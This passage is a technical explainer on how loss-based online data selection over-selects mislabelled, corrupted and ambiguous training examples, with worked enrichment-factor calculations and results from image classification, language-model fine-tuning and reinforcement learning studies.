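# Side effects of loss-based data selection on label noise, outliers and underrepresented groups

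## How loss-based selection changes what a model trains on

Loss-based data selection methods train a neural network more on the examples it currently predicts badly. Ordinary training uses every example equally often, but a network soon predicts many examples with near certainty, and training on those again changes it very little. Engineers have therefore built procedures that skip them to save computation. As a side effect, the network trains on a different mixture of examples than the one collected, with a larger share of hard examples. An example may be hard because it is rare or because its label is wrong, and its loss can be the same in both cases.

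### One training step

A classifier outputs a probability for each possible label. Its loss on an example measures how badly it predicts that example's label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, and the loss has no upper limit. The formula uses the label in the dataset even if it is wrong, so a classifier that confidently recognises a cat has a high loss on the picture if it is labelled "dog". In a language model, the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a document's loss is the average over its tokens.

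Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the network's parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Under uniform sampling, the baseline for judging any selection method, every example is equally likely to be in the batch.

Online batch selection chooses which examples to train on before each update. An early version, *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2015), ranked the training examples by their latest known loss and set each one's chance of selection by its rank. In the form described in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022), each training step draws a large batch of candidates at random,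 scores them all and updates the model on only the top scorers. The fraction kept is the selection budget, which was 10% in that paper's experiments. For fine-tuning language models, *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps 64 of 128 candidates. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) describes the same proportion in recent selectors for pretraining, which draw twice as many documents as the step needs, score them and train on half.

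### The scoring rules

The simplest rule is to keep the examples with the highest losses. *Ordered SGD* (Kawaguchi and Lu, 2019) draws *s* examples and trains on the *q* with the largest losses. Its default setting starts with *q* = *s*, which is uniform sampling, and lowers *q* as training accuracy rises, to half the batch at 80%, a quarter at 90%, an eighth at 95% and a sixteenth at 99.5%. Selection is therefore strictest late in training, when the few examples that still have a high loss are probably unusual in some way.

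Selective-Backprop, which Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, uses a lottery instead of a cut-off. The program compares an example's loss with the losses of recent examples and finds its percentile, written CDF(loss), a number between 0 and 1. It then keeps the example with probability

CDF(loss)^β,

where a larger β means harsher selection. With β = 2, an example of median loss has a 25% chance and one at the 90th percentile an 81% chance. Percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average chance is the integral of *u*^β over that interval, which is 1/(β+1). Setting β to 1, 2 or 3 thus keeps about a half, a third or a quarter of the examples. Those are also the fractions that Jiang and colleagues used on their three image datasets.

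Other methods sample examples in proportion to a score. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, start from the gradient norm, the length of an example's gradient, which measures how far training on that example alone would move the parameters. Sampling in proportion to this norm, with a correction described below, gives the least noisy training steps. Computing the norm for every candidate is slow, so they derived an upper bound on it that needs only the network's predictions.

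Loss can stand in for gradient norm and takes less compute. In *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017), the same two researchers found that examples with a high gradient norm also had a high loss, although some examples in a text dataset had a high loss and almost no gradient. A year later they called the loss a not particularly good approximation. As the probability the network assigns to the label approaches zero, cross-entropy grows without limit, while the norm of the gradient at the network's output never exceeds √2. Sampling in proportion to loss therefore tends to favour, even more strongly than sampling by gradient norm, examples where the network confidently predicts a different label from the one given.

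The learnability score takes the loss and subtracts something from it. Mindermann and colleagues train a separate reference model on held-out data and score each candidate by

current model's loss − reference model's loss.

The learnability score, also called the reducible holdout loss, is the current model's loss on an example minus the reference model's loss. Suppose the current model has a loss of 4.6 on two examples, and the reference model has a loss of 0.1 on the first and 4.5 on the second. Ranking by loss treats the two alike. Their learnability scores are 4.5 and 0.1, so ranking by learnability is likely to select only the first, which the reference model could predict from other data. An example that the current model has already learnt scores near zero or below.

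Mindermann and colleagues derived the formula by looking for the candidate that would most reduce the loss on held-out data if the model trained on it. They used Bayes' rule to express that reduction as a difference between two losses. To make the score practical to compute, they replaced exact Bayesian inference with ordinary training, kept the reference model fixed while the main model learned, and used a smaller reference model. On a set of handwritten digits, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from the most faithful version they could feasibly compute. The score used in practice is therefore a fairly rough approximation of the derived one, and it carries over the reference model's weaknesses, which may include poor performance on rare groups.

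### The correction, and what happens without it

Picking some examples more often than others need not change what the network learns to do. If a procedure picks example *i* out of *N* with probability *p*ᵢ and multiplies its gradient by 1/(*N*·*p*ᵢ), the example contributes on average *p*ᵢ × 1/(*N*·*p*ᵢ) = 1/*N* of its gradient, whatever *p*ᵢ is. An example with four times the usual chance of selection counts for a quarter as much each time it appears. Katharopoulos and Fleuret apply this weighting by drawing a large batch uniformly, resampling a smaller one according to the scores, and weighting each example in it by the inverse of its probability. The expected gradient is exactly that of uniform sampling, and only the noise around it changes.

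This correction is impractical for a rule that keeps only the top scorers. Within a given set of candidates, the examples it rejects had no chance of being selected. Even averaged over all the sets that might have been drawn, an example of median loss has almost no chance of ranking in the top 100 of 1,000, so the inverse of its selection probability is too large to use as a weight.

Kawaguchi and Lu proved what such a rule does instead. Sort all *n* training examples from the highest loss to the lowest. Their procedure follows an unbiased estimate of a gradient, but the gradient belongs to a new objective, in which the *j*-th highest loss has the weight γⱼ/*q* (the ordinary objective gives every loss the weight 1/*n*). Here γⱼ is the probability that this example both turns up in a random batch of *s* and ranks among the *q* largest losses there:

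γⱼ = Σ C(*j*−1, *l*) · C(*n*−*j*, *s*−*l*−1) / C(*n*, *s*), summing over *l* from 0 to *q*−1.

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and *l* is the number of batch members with a higher loss. If *q* = *s*, all the weights are equal and the objective is the average loss again. If *q* = 1 and the batch is the whole dataset, only the example with the highest loss counts. Longer training does not undo these effects, because the procedure approaches a different minimum.

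The workshop version of Mindermann and colleagues' paper, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning, and not yet learned* (2021), acknowledges that selection without the weights biases the location of the minimum, but adds that this bias can improve test performance. Kawaguchi and Lu introduced the bias deliberately, because they wanted the model to attend to small clusters of data that have little effect on the average loss. For this to help, they wrote, the clusters must not be outliers or by-products of noise.

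On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mindermann and colleagues got 90% final test accuracy from selection by highest loss and 87% from uniform sampling when the labels were clean. After they randomly switched 10% of the labels, selection by highest loss ended at 28% and selection by highest gradient norm at 23%, while uniform sampling ended at 85%. Gradient-norm sampling with the inverse-probability correction ended at 84%. This suggests that the correction helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the corrected method also samples at random, while the highest-loss and highest-gradient-norm rules take the top scorers.

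### The enrichment factor

All of these rules change a given category's share of the training data. The enrichment factor *E* measures this change as the category's share of the selected data divided by its share of the candidates.

Suppose a fraction *r* of *N* candidates belongs to the category. A fraction *S* of its members survives selection, and a fraction *S′* of all the other candidates does. The selected batch then contains *rSN* members of the category and (1−*r*)*S′N* others, so the category's share of it is *rS* / (*rS* + (1−*r*)*S′*). Dividing by *r* gives

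*E* = *S* / (*rS* + (1−*r*)*S′*).

The denominator is just the selection budget, the fraction of all candidates that survives. So *E* compares the category's survival rate with the average survival rate, and it is above 1 exactly when the category survives more often than everything else. (Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) state the same identity for poisoned examples in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*.)

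*E* has two upper limits, and the lower one applies. *S* cannot exceed 1, so *E* cannot exceed 1/budget. A category also cannot fill more than the whole batch, so *rE* cannot exceed 1 and *E* cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a budget of one half, no category can more than double its share. At 10%, a category's share can grow tenfold. Fan and Jaggi ran experiments with up to 64 times as much candidate text as training text, and at that ratio the first limit is 64.

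Suppose selection keeps 100 of 1,000 candidates, including 60 of the 100 in one category. Then *r* = 0.1, *S* = 0.6 and *S′* = 40/900, or about 0.044, and the enrichment factor is 0.6/0.1 = 6. The category grows from 10% of the candidates to 60% of the examples used in the update, while the share of all other examples falls from 90% to 40%. These percentages count examples. High-loss examples usually have larger gradients, so the category's share of the influence on the parameters is probably greater than 60%.

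The inverse-probability correction would reverse the shift. If every member of the category had a 0.6 chance of being selected, each of its 60 selected examples gets a weight of 1/0.6, for a total of 100. Each of the 40 other selected examples gets a weight of 22.5, for a total of 900. This restores the original proportions, even though the same 100 examples went into the update. Knowing what a model trained on therefore requires the weights as well as the list of selected examples.

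The ceilings also make it easy to check published numbers. Chen and colleagues corrupted 20% of their training responses and report that when the highest-loss rule kept 64 of 128 responses, 43.6% of the selected data was corrupted. On average, 128 responses would include 25.6 corrupted ones, so even if the rule had picked them all, they would have made up only 40% of the 64 selected. The reported figure therefore does not fit the set-up and is best disregarded.

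An enrichment factor holds for one moment in training. As the network learns a category, the category's loss falls, and so does its enrichment. But Jiang and colleagues point out that the loss on an example may climb again after several epochs (passes through the data) without training on it. They also saw the selection chances of individual images fluctuate more under their method than in ordinary training. For a whole run, the quantity to estimate is the effective training distribution, which is the mixture of examples that the model was updated on over all the steps.

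### Exposure and outcome

Enrichment describes exposure, meaning what the model trains on. What the model then gets right is its outcome. Neither settles the other.

Low exposure often does no harm. Selective-Backprop skips easy images most of the time, and Jiang and colleagues found that the resulting networks were somewhat less confident about easy test images but lost no test accuracy. Selection also helped a lot with hard images. Ten epochs into training, the network with selection correctly classified 29% of the test images at the 20th percentile of its confidence in the true label, compared with 3% at the same percentile for the network without selection. A rule that favours bad data does not always ruin the model either. Selective-Backprop's final accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary training with 1% or 10% of the training labels flipped, but it did worse with 20% flipped.

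*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the loss on one class more heavily than the other at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough epochs most of the weighted networks classified images as dogs about as often as unweighted ones did. This is probably because a large network can fit every training example, so it no longer has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other. In simple linear models, the boundary between classes ends up where the gap between them is widest, which depends on the positions of the examples and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later developed a theory of the effect, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance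 Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading.

Byrd and Lipton's result for down-weighting does not show that the effect of selection fades too. Their down-weighted examples stayed in the training set, whereas an example that is never selected has no influence on the boundary, and they also contrast down-weighting with removing examples. Some of the effect came back when they added L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) or batch normalisation (a rescaling of signals inside the network), which are both common. The fading also takes time. Their image classifiers trained for 1,000 epochs, while models trained on web-scale data often reach their best performance in less than half an epoch, as Mindermann and colleagues note.

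A model's task accuracy is also an unreliable guide to what it trained on. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned the same language model on data chosen by several online selectors, with equal budgets and a common pool of about 300,000 instructions and responses. Some selectors produced models with statistically indistinguishable task accuracy but sharp differences in how often they refused requests, how long their answers were and how readily they agreed with a user's false premises. Zeng and colleagues could predict the direction of these differences from the kinds of response each selector had over-represented, but not from the accuracy scores.

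## Why wrongly labelled examples are over-selected

A wrongly labelled picture has a high loss once the classifier recognises what it shows. For example, a classifier with ten classes might give a picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and divide the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other nine classes, about 0.011 each. If the label is "cat", the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the label is any of the other nine, the loss is −ln(0.1/9), or about 4.50, which is about 43 times as high.

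Suppose the highest-loss rule keeps 100 of 1,000 candidates, and 100 of the 1,000 have wrong labels. If every picture were like this cat, all 100 kept examples would be mislabelled. Real data also contains correctly labelled examples that are hard to classify. Even if 18 of those are kept, the other 82 kept examples are mislabelled. The enrichment factor for wrong labels is then 8.2, out of a maximum of 10, and the rule keeps only 2% of the 900 correctly labelled examples.

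The probability of 0.9 is realistic. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. If 10% of cat pictures carry a random wrong label and the network cannot tell which ones, its best prediction for any cat is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.011 for each other class. Ordinary training on noisy data therefore moves a network towards predictions that give wrongly labelled examples a much higher loss than correctly labelled ones.

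Natural labelling mistakes are less random, so the gap in loss between wrong and right labels is smaller. If the classifier gives a cat 0.6 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog", the label "dog" has a loss of 1.05 and the right label 0.51. If the true class has more than half the probability, every wrong label on that picture has a higher loss than the right one. But a correctly labelled picture can have a higher loss than a different, mislabelled one. For example, a correctly labelled picture whose class gets a probability of only 0.3 has a loss of 1.20, so it ranks above the cat labelled "dog".

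### How the gap opens and closes

An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so every label, right or wrong, has a loss of about 2.30, and loss-based selection cannot yet favour wrong labels. Once the true class has a probability of 0.5, with the rest split evenly among the other nine classes, the loss is 0.69 for a right label and 2.89 for a wrong one. At 0.99, the losses are 0.01 and 6.80.

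The network learns from the correct labels first because they agree with one another. Among 1,000 cat pictures with 10% label noise, 900 are labelled "cat" and the other 100 are spread across nine other classes, about 11 pictures in each. A parameter change that helps the network fit one correctly labelled cat helps it fit most of the others, but to fit a wrong label it has to use features peculiar to that picture. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites two earlier studies of this order of learning. Liu and colleagues (2020) found that networks learn clean patterns before they memorise wrong labels. Tänzer and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned the language model BERT to find names in noisily labelled text, distinguished phases of fitting, settling and memorisation.

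After enough passes through the data, a large network memorises even the wrong labels. It gives them a high probability, so the loss on those examples drops to the level of the others and the rule stops picking them. A low enrichment factor late in training is therefore no evidence that the run was clean, because the network has already fitted the wrong labels by then. Selection probably also makes memorisation happen sooner, because it uses wrongly labelled examples more often. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a wrongly labelled picture is used in the update 82% of the time it comes up, and a correctly labelled one 2% of the time.

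When a model trains for less than one pass over the data, it scores each candidate before training on it. It has had no chance to memorise the wrong labels, so wrongly labelled examples keep their high loss and over-selection can continue until the end of the run.

Before memorisation sets in, heavy selection of wrong labels also damages the predictions that gave those labels high losses. Almost all the cat pictures used in the updates have some other label, so the predicted probability of "cat" for these pictures falls. The objective that Kawaguchi and Lu derived for top-loss rules can be used to calculate how far. Suppose that there are ten classes, that 10% of the labels are wrong at random, that the network cannot memorise individual pictures, and that training minimises the average of the highest 10% of losses. While the true class has a probability above 0.1, the wrong labels make up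 exactly that top 10%, and moving probability from the true class to the others lowers the objective. Below 0.1, the right labels have the highest losses, and raising the probability of the true class lowers the objective. The best solution is therefore 0.1 for every class, which is equivalent to guessing at random. Real networks do memorise, so this is a limiting case, but it shows that the rule can destroy accuracy even when the training has no bugs.

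### Selection by lottery

Selective-Backprop gives each example a chance equal to the percentile of its loss raised to the power β, so even easy examples sometimes get through. This limits the enrichment of wrong labels. If a fraction *w* of the labels is wrong, and all of those have higher losses than all the right ones, wrong labels occupy the percentiles from 1 − *w* to 1. Integrating the chances over that range gives their share of the selected data:

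1 − (1 − *w*)^(β+1).

If 10% of examples are wrongly labelled and they have the highest losses, they make up 27% of the selected examples at β = 2, which selects a third of the data. Selecting only the 10% of examples with the highest losses could raise that share to 100%.

In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of how this affects accuracy. They corrupted 25% or 50% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and trained a large image network for 100 epochs, with five runs per setting. In one version, they replaced labels with random ones. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a random label has a one in ten chance of matching the original. Randomizing 25% of the labels therefore makes about 22.5% of them wrong, and randomizing 50% makes about 45% wrong. The test errors in this table come from the paper, and the shares of wrong labels come from this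 calculation.

| Random labels | Training | Wrong labels in the updates, at most | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Uniform sampling | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| 25% | Selective-Backprop, keeping half | 40% | 9.0% |
| 25% | Selective-Backprop, keeping a third | 53% | 12.3% |
| 50% | Uniform sampling | 45% | 13.3% |
| 50% | Selective-Backprop, keeping half | 70% | 14.7% |
| 50% | Selective-Backprop, keeping a third | 83% | 33.7% |

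On the uncorrupted images, all three ways of training had an error between 4.3% and 4.4%, so the differences in the table come from the corruption. The jump in the last row makes sense given how often each label appears. With uniform sampling and 45% wrong labels, the right label appears 55% of the time and each wrong one 5%. In the last row, the right label may be down to 17%, with each wrong one at 9%. The right label is still the most common, though only by a small margin, which is probably why the network does much better than chance. Hu and colleagues report the lowest error each run reached, and the error at the end may have been higher, since memorisation happens late in training.

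Jiang and colleagues called Selective-Backprop robust to modest amounts of label error because, of the noise levels they tested (1%, 10% and 20%), only the highest reduced final accuracy, as the network overfitted to the wrong labels. With their CIFAR-10 budget of one third, the formula puts the share of wrong labels in the updates at no more than 3%, 27% and 49% respectively, so correct labels were always in the majority, though only just at 20% noise. Their claim is therefore believable for their method and budget, but it doesn't carry over to stricter selection rules at the same noise level.

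### Corrupted images and the entropy variant

Hu and colleagues also corrupted images without changing their labels. In some runs they shuffled the pixels in the same order for every image, and in others they replaced the images with Gaussian noise, random pixel values with the original average and spread. With half the images corrupted, Selective-Backprop at a budget of a third had an error of 10.0% with shuffled pixels, compared with 6.9% for uniform sampling, and 17.9% with Gaussian noise, compared with 6.7%. Corrupted examples took up more than their share of the training batches for all three kinds of corruption.

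The difference between the two kinds of image probably arises because a fixed shuffle keeps a picture's information. A network can in principle learn to classify shuffled pictures, and their loss then falls. A Gaussian image contains no information about its label, so its loss can fall only if the network memorises it, and it keeps ranking high until then.

To fix this, Hu and colleagues replaced the loss with the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is high when the network is unsure between several classes. The formula doesn't use the label. The cat in the first example has an entropy of 0.54 whether it is labelled "cat" or "truck", so random label errors don't make an example more likely to be selected. With 50% random labels, the entropy version got within a fifth of the error of ordinary training after half as many training examples. With Gaussian images, it did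 slightly worse than selection by loss, because networks tend to be unsure about pictures of pure noise.

### Seven training rules at 10% label noise

Mindermann and colleagues ran the widest comparison of selection rules on noisy labels. They trained on three sets of small photographs, first with the original labels and then with 10% of the labels switched at random. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and CINIC-10 is a larger set with ten. The online selectors kept 10% of the candidates at each step. Each cell gives the final test accuracy with the original labels, then with 10% noise.

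| Training rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 90% → 28% | 42% → 4% | 36% → 16% |
| Highest gradient norm | 61% → 23% | 42% → 4% | 50% → 16% |
| Gradient norm, with inverse-probability weights | 89% → 84% | 55% → 48% | 82% → 79% |
| Most uncertain examples, chosen before training | 55% → 48% | 18% → 14% | 39% → 39% |
| Lowest reference-model loss | 60% → 62% | 43% → 43% | 60% → 64% |
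| Uniform sampling | 87% → 85% | 54% → 50% | 80% → 78% |
| Highest learnability score | 91% → 91% | 61% → 60% | 83% → 82% |

With noisy labels, selecting the examples with the highest loss or gradient norm gave accuracy not far above chance, as the limiting case would suggest. Chance is 10% on the ten-class datasets and 1% on CIFAR-100. Mindermann and colleagues tracked which examples were selected and describe those chosen by these two rules as overwhelmingly mislabelled.

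These two rules have problems besides label noise. With the original labels, the highest-loss rule was already 44 points behind uniform sampling on CINIC-10 and 12 points behind on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 column is the clearest evidence about wrong labels, because it is the only one where a good result became very bad when noise was added.

Avoiding wrong labels isn't enough for good training. Selecting the examples with the lowest reference-model loss is hardly affected by label noise, but it keeps choosing easy examples that the network has already learned, and it ends up performing well below uniform sampling.

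The learnability score subtracts the reference model's loss from the main model's, so wrongly labelled examples score low when the reference model also gives their labels a low probability. Suppose the reference model gives the true class a probability of 0.9. At the start of the main run, when every loss is 2.30, a correctly labelled example scores 2.30 − 0.105 = 2.20 and a wrongly labelled one scores 2.30 − 4.50 = −2.20. The ranking reverses if the main model later gives the true class 0.99 while the reference model stays at 0.9, because the wrong label then scores 6.80 − 4.50 = 2.30 and the right one −0.10. Mindermann and colleagues found no sign of this reversal on average. Over 150 epochs, their learnability rule selected fewer wrong labels than uniform sampling did, even with a small reference model.

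In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, selection worked better when the reference model did not learn from the selected data. Final accuracy was 88.6% with a fixed reference model and 86.1% with one that was continually updated, which also led to more wrong labels being selected late in the run. An update on a wrong label lowers both models' losses on it, so the difference between them stays large and the example can be selected again.

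Random switching is an artificial kind of noise, so Mindermann and colleagues also tested two other kinds on handwritten digits. They flipped the labels of four easily confused digits half the time, turning 2s into 5s for example, and they trained on generated digits that could be read as more than one number. Selection by loss and by gradient norm, which had sped up training on ordinary digits, got worse with both kinds. Ambiguous digits can rank highly even when their labels aren't wrong. If a shape is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, the best possible prediction has a loss of 0.69, so once the loss on clear digits has fallen to 0.01, the ambiguous ones stay near the top of the ranking however long training continues.

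### Is the missing correction to blame?

In the CIFAR-10 column, gradient-norm selection did far better under noise with inverse-probability weights than without them. The uncorrected bias does not necessarily explain the whole difference, because the weighted rule was already 28 points ahead with the original labels. Adding noise lowered the weighted rule's score by 5 points and the unweighted rule's by 38.

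The weighted rule may also have selected less than its name suggests. Mindermann and colleagues followed Katharopoulos and Fleuret's implementation, which samples unevenly only when this is predicted to help. Hu and colleagues ran a version that sampled by loss without weights. With 50% random labels, its error was between 13.1% and 13.2%, no worse than the 13.3% of uniform sampling. They believe the program had switched selection off at most steps. A rule without weights can therefore avoid harm if it rarely selects, and rare selection may also partly explain the weighted rule's 84%.

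The learnability-score rule also takes the top 10% and applies no weights, and it reached 91%. The highest-loss rule therefore fails because its gradient is biased towards wrong labels, not because the gradient is biased at all. Weights can at best undo that bias, so a correctly weighted method still learns from the wrong labels in their natural proportion. Measuring how much of the harm the weights remove would require running the same random sampling with and without them on the same noisy data, which neither paper did.

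### Naturally noisy data

Mindermann and colleagues compared selection rules on Clothing-1M, a widely used benchmark for noisy labels with over a million clothing pictures in 14 classes and labels taken from the web. The highest-loss rule reached 65% test accuracy and the highest-gradient-norm rule 64%, compared with 70% for both uniform sampling and the weighted gradient-norm rule, and 72% for learnability selection. The highest-loss rule needed eight epochs to reach 60%, while uniform sampling needed two and learnability selection needed one. These accuracies are averages over all test pictures and don't show accuracy on the worst class.

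A drop of 5 points is much smaller than the collapse on CIFAR-10, although the budget was the same. Two differences in set-up probably explain much of this. The network for Clothing-1M had already trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, so it had useful features before it was trained on any of the wrong labels. Mistakes in web labels are also presumably mostly between similar garments, where the loss gap is smaller and the wrong label is less misleading. It is unknown how much of the 5-point drop comes from wrong labels, because the data also contains unclear pictures and rare kinds of clothing, which the highest-loss rule favours too.

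Selection by loss does not always do badly on data with natural label noise. On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the highest-loss rule ended at 78%, uniform sampling at 76% and learnability selection at 80%. Mindermann and colleagues describe this dataset as noisy too. But it has only two classes, of unequal size, so a rule that favours hard examples may have gained more from the smaller class than it lost to wrong labels. The highest-loss rule's 2-point lead is also weak evidence, since the results of uniform sampling varied a lot between runs.

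### Fine-tuning language models on wrong responses

Noise at roughly this level is apparently common in data for language models. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Gao and colleagues (2024) that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. A preference pair records which of two responses is better, and developers use them to adjust a model's behaviour.

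Ordinary fine-tuning tolerates the lower end of that range much better than the upper end. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports accuracies for three language models trained, without data selection, to tell positive from negative reviews. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.7% for GPT-2, from 94.4% to 90.7% for Qwen2 and from 94.1% to 91.6% for Llama-2. With 40% flipped, it fell to 75.5%, 57.7% and 85.1% respectively. Typing and grammar errors in the reviews made almost no difference. A selection rule that keeps half the candidates can at worst raise the share of wrong labels from 20% to 40%, which could take a model like Qwen2 from a small loss of accuracy to near-random answers.

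Chen and colleagues tested data selection under such noise. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks (general knowledge, science questions, school mathematics and programming) after replacing 20% or 40% of the responses with responses to other prompts from the same task. Every selector kept 64 of 128 candidates per step. The middle columns show the average accuracy across the four tasks at each corruption level.

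| Selector | 0% | 20% | 40% | Corrupted share of selected data, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 128 candidates) | 54.2 | 51.1 | 47.4 | 20% |
| Random half | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.7 | 20% |
| Highest loss | 52.8 | 47.2 | 41.9 | at most 40% |
| CRAIG | 53.4 | 49.8 | 45.6 | 29.8% |
| GradMatch | 53.7 | 50.2 | 46.3 | 27.5% |
| UDS | 56.0 | 53.1 | 49.4 | 15.2% |
| GREATS | 54.6 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 9.8% |
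| LOOM | 56.5 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 3.6% |

The highest-loss rule is best compared with the random half, because both train on 64 responses per step. The rule's accuracy was 0.2 points higher on clean data, 2.4 points lower at 20% corruption and 3.8 points lower at 40%. Programming suffered most. At 20% corruption, the model solved 18.8% of the test problems after highest-loss selection and 22.8% after random selection. The published share for the highest-loss rule is impossible, so the table gives the highest possible value instead. That mistake is a reason to treat the other shares with some caution, though their order fits the accuracies reasonably well.

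These losses are much smaller than those on CIFAR-10, most obviously because the budget limits the enrichment factor to 2. Chen and colleagues also trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA), not the whole network. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites Kim and colleagues' (2024) finding that such methods usually tolerate label noise better than full fine-tuning because they have less capacity to memorise. In addition, a response to the wrong prompt is still ordinary text in the right format, so the model can predict many of its tokens from the preceding ones, and the average loss rises less than it does for a wrong class label.

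### Why matching a batch's own gradient favours noise

CRAIG and GradMatch choose a weighted subset of the batch whose combined gradient is as close as possible to that of the whole batch, rather than selecting for high loss. Both still selected disproportionately many corrupted responses. Chen and colleagues explain that this happens because the gradient the subset has to match includes every example, corrupted ones too.

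The target is the average of all *B* gradients in the batch. How well example *j* fits this target depends on the inner product of its gradient *g*ⱼ with the average, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The average includes *g*ⱼ itself, so the inner product contains the term ‖*g*ⱼ‖²/*B*, the squared length of *g*ⱼ divided by the batch size. This term is larger for examples with longer gradients, whether or not they resemble the other gradients in the batch.

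Suppose the batch has 128 examples. An ordinary example's gradient has an average inner product of 1 with the other 127 gradients and a squared length of 10. A corrupted example's gradient has a lower average inner product, 0.2, but a squared length of 200. If the score is the average inner product with the whole batch, including the example itself, the ordinary example scores (127 × 1 + 10)/128 = 1.07 and the corrupted one scores (127 × 0.2 + 200)/128 = 1.76. If the example itself is left out, they score 1 and 0.2.

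Chen and colleagues' selector, LOOM, leaves each example out of its own target in this way. When they put the self-comparison back and changed nothing else, average accuracy on clean data fell by 2.8 points. The unwanted credit is divided by *B*, so it shrinks as the batch grows. With 16 candidates, GradMatch was 1.4 points worse than training on the whole batch, and with 256 it was 0.4 points worse.

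LOOM's filter also gives low weights to some good examples. Chen and colleagues inspected the 500 examples with the lowest weights from one run on the general-knowledge data, to which they had added no noise. In 31% the answer didn't fit the question, and another 19% were cut off or malformed. But a further 19% were correct and well formed but conflicted with the rest of their batch. When the researchers pooled all four training sets, LOOM also gave too little weight to school mathematics, which made up 5% of the pool, and accuracy on it fell slightly below that of ordinary training. Comparing examples only with others from the same source fixed this, but requires knowing each example's source.

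UDS and GREATS selected a smaller share of corrupted responses than the data contained. UDS scores candidates by the model's outputs and by how much the candidates differ from one another. GREATS uses five trusted examples per task and favours candidates whose gradients should lower the loss on those examples. Chen and colleagues tested learnability scores only on clean data, where selecting by them did slightly worse than training on everything, so their experiment doesn't show whether the strong result on noisy photographs carries over to language models. Zhang and colleagues' version of the score needs no separate reference model. It takes the model's loss on a response and subtracts the same model's loss when the prompt also contains trusted examples.

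### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem and receives a reward for each, here 1 if a judge model accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. There is no label from which to compute a loss, so some selectors score problems by their pass rate, the fraction of answers accepted. If all the answers pass or all fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A common rule is therefore to favour problems with pass rates close to 50%.

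*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on mathematics problems with the model Qwen3-8B-Base. For half of the problems, the reward was replaced with a coin flip that ignored the answer. These problems have an expected pass rate of exactly 50%, the rate the rule favours most. With 16 answers per problem, the paper's standard setting, 79% of coin-flip problems get between 6 and 10 passes. A problem with a genuine reward has to be of just the right difficulty for the model to fall in that range.

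Coin-flip problems made up 82% of the rule's selection at the start and 87% after 100 training steps. These shares give enrichment factors of 1.6 and 1.7, where the maximum of 2 would mean that the rule selected only coin-flip problems. After 100 steps, the model averaged 15.2% on two sets of competition problems, compared with 37.2% after random selection. The rule does less harm when the rewards are sound. On a large web collection of problems with no added corruption, Yang and colleagues measured an average of 44.3% over several tests for the rule and 45.0% for random selection.

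The rise from 82% to 87% has no counterpart in image classification, where a wrong label is the same each time, so a network can memorise it and eventually lower its loss. A coin flip is random on every attempt, so the coin-flip problems stay at a pass rate near 50% however long the model trains, while genuine problems leave that range as the model learns to solve them.

GradAlign, Yang and colleagues' selector, compares the direction of each problem's gradient with the average direction on a small set of trusted problems. The share of coin-flip problems in its selection rose from 18% at the start to 30% after 100 steps, and the model averaged 44.4%. With a selector that used agreement among the training problems instead of trusted ones, the share rose from 34% to 48% by step 100, almost the same as random selection. Accuracy was lower when Yang and colleagues scored problems by the plain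 inner product, which also gives longer gradients more weight, as in the batch-matching methods.

Coin flips are close to the worst case for a rule based on pass rates. A wrong entry in the answer key is a more common fault. It makes the judge reject the model's correct answers every time, so the pass rate stays near zero and the same rule would skip the problem.

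## Telling wrong labels, outliers and rare valid examples apart

An example can have a high loss for at least five reasons:

- Its label is wrong. SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, lists "Lacks depth" as positive. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) turned up this mistake and others in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*.
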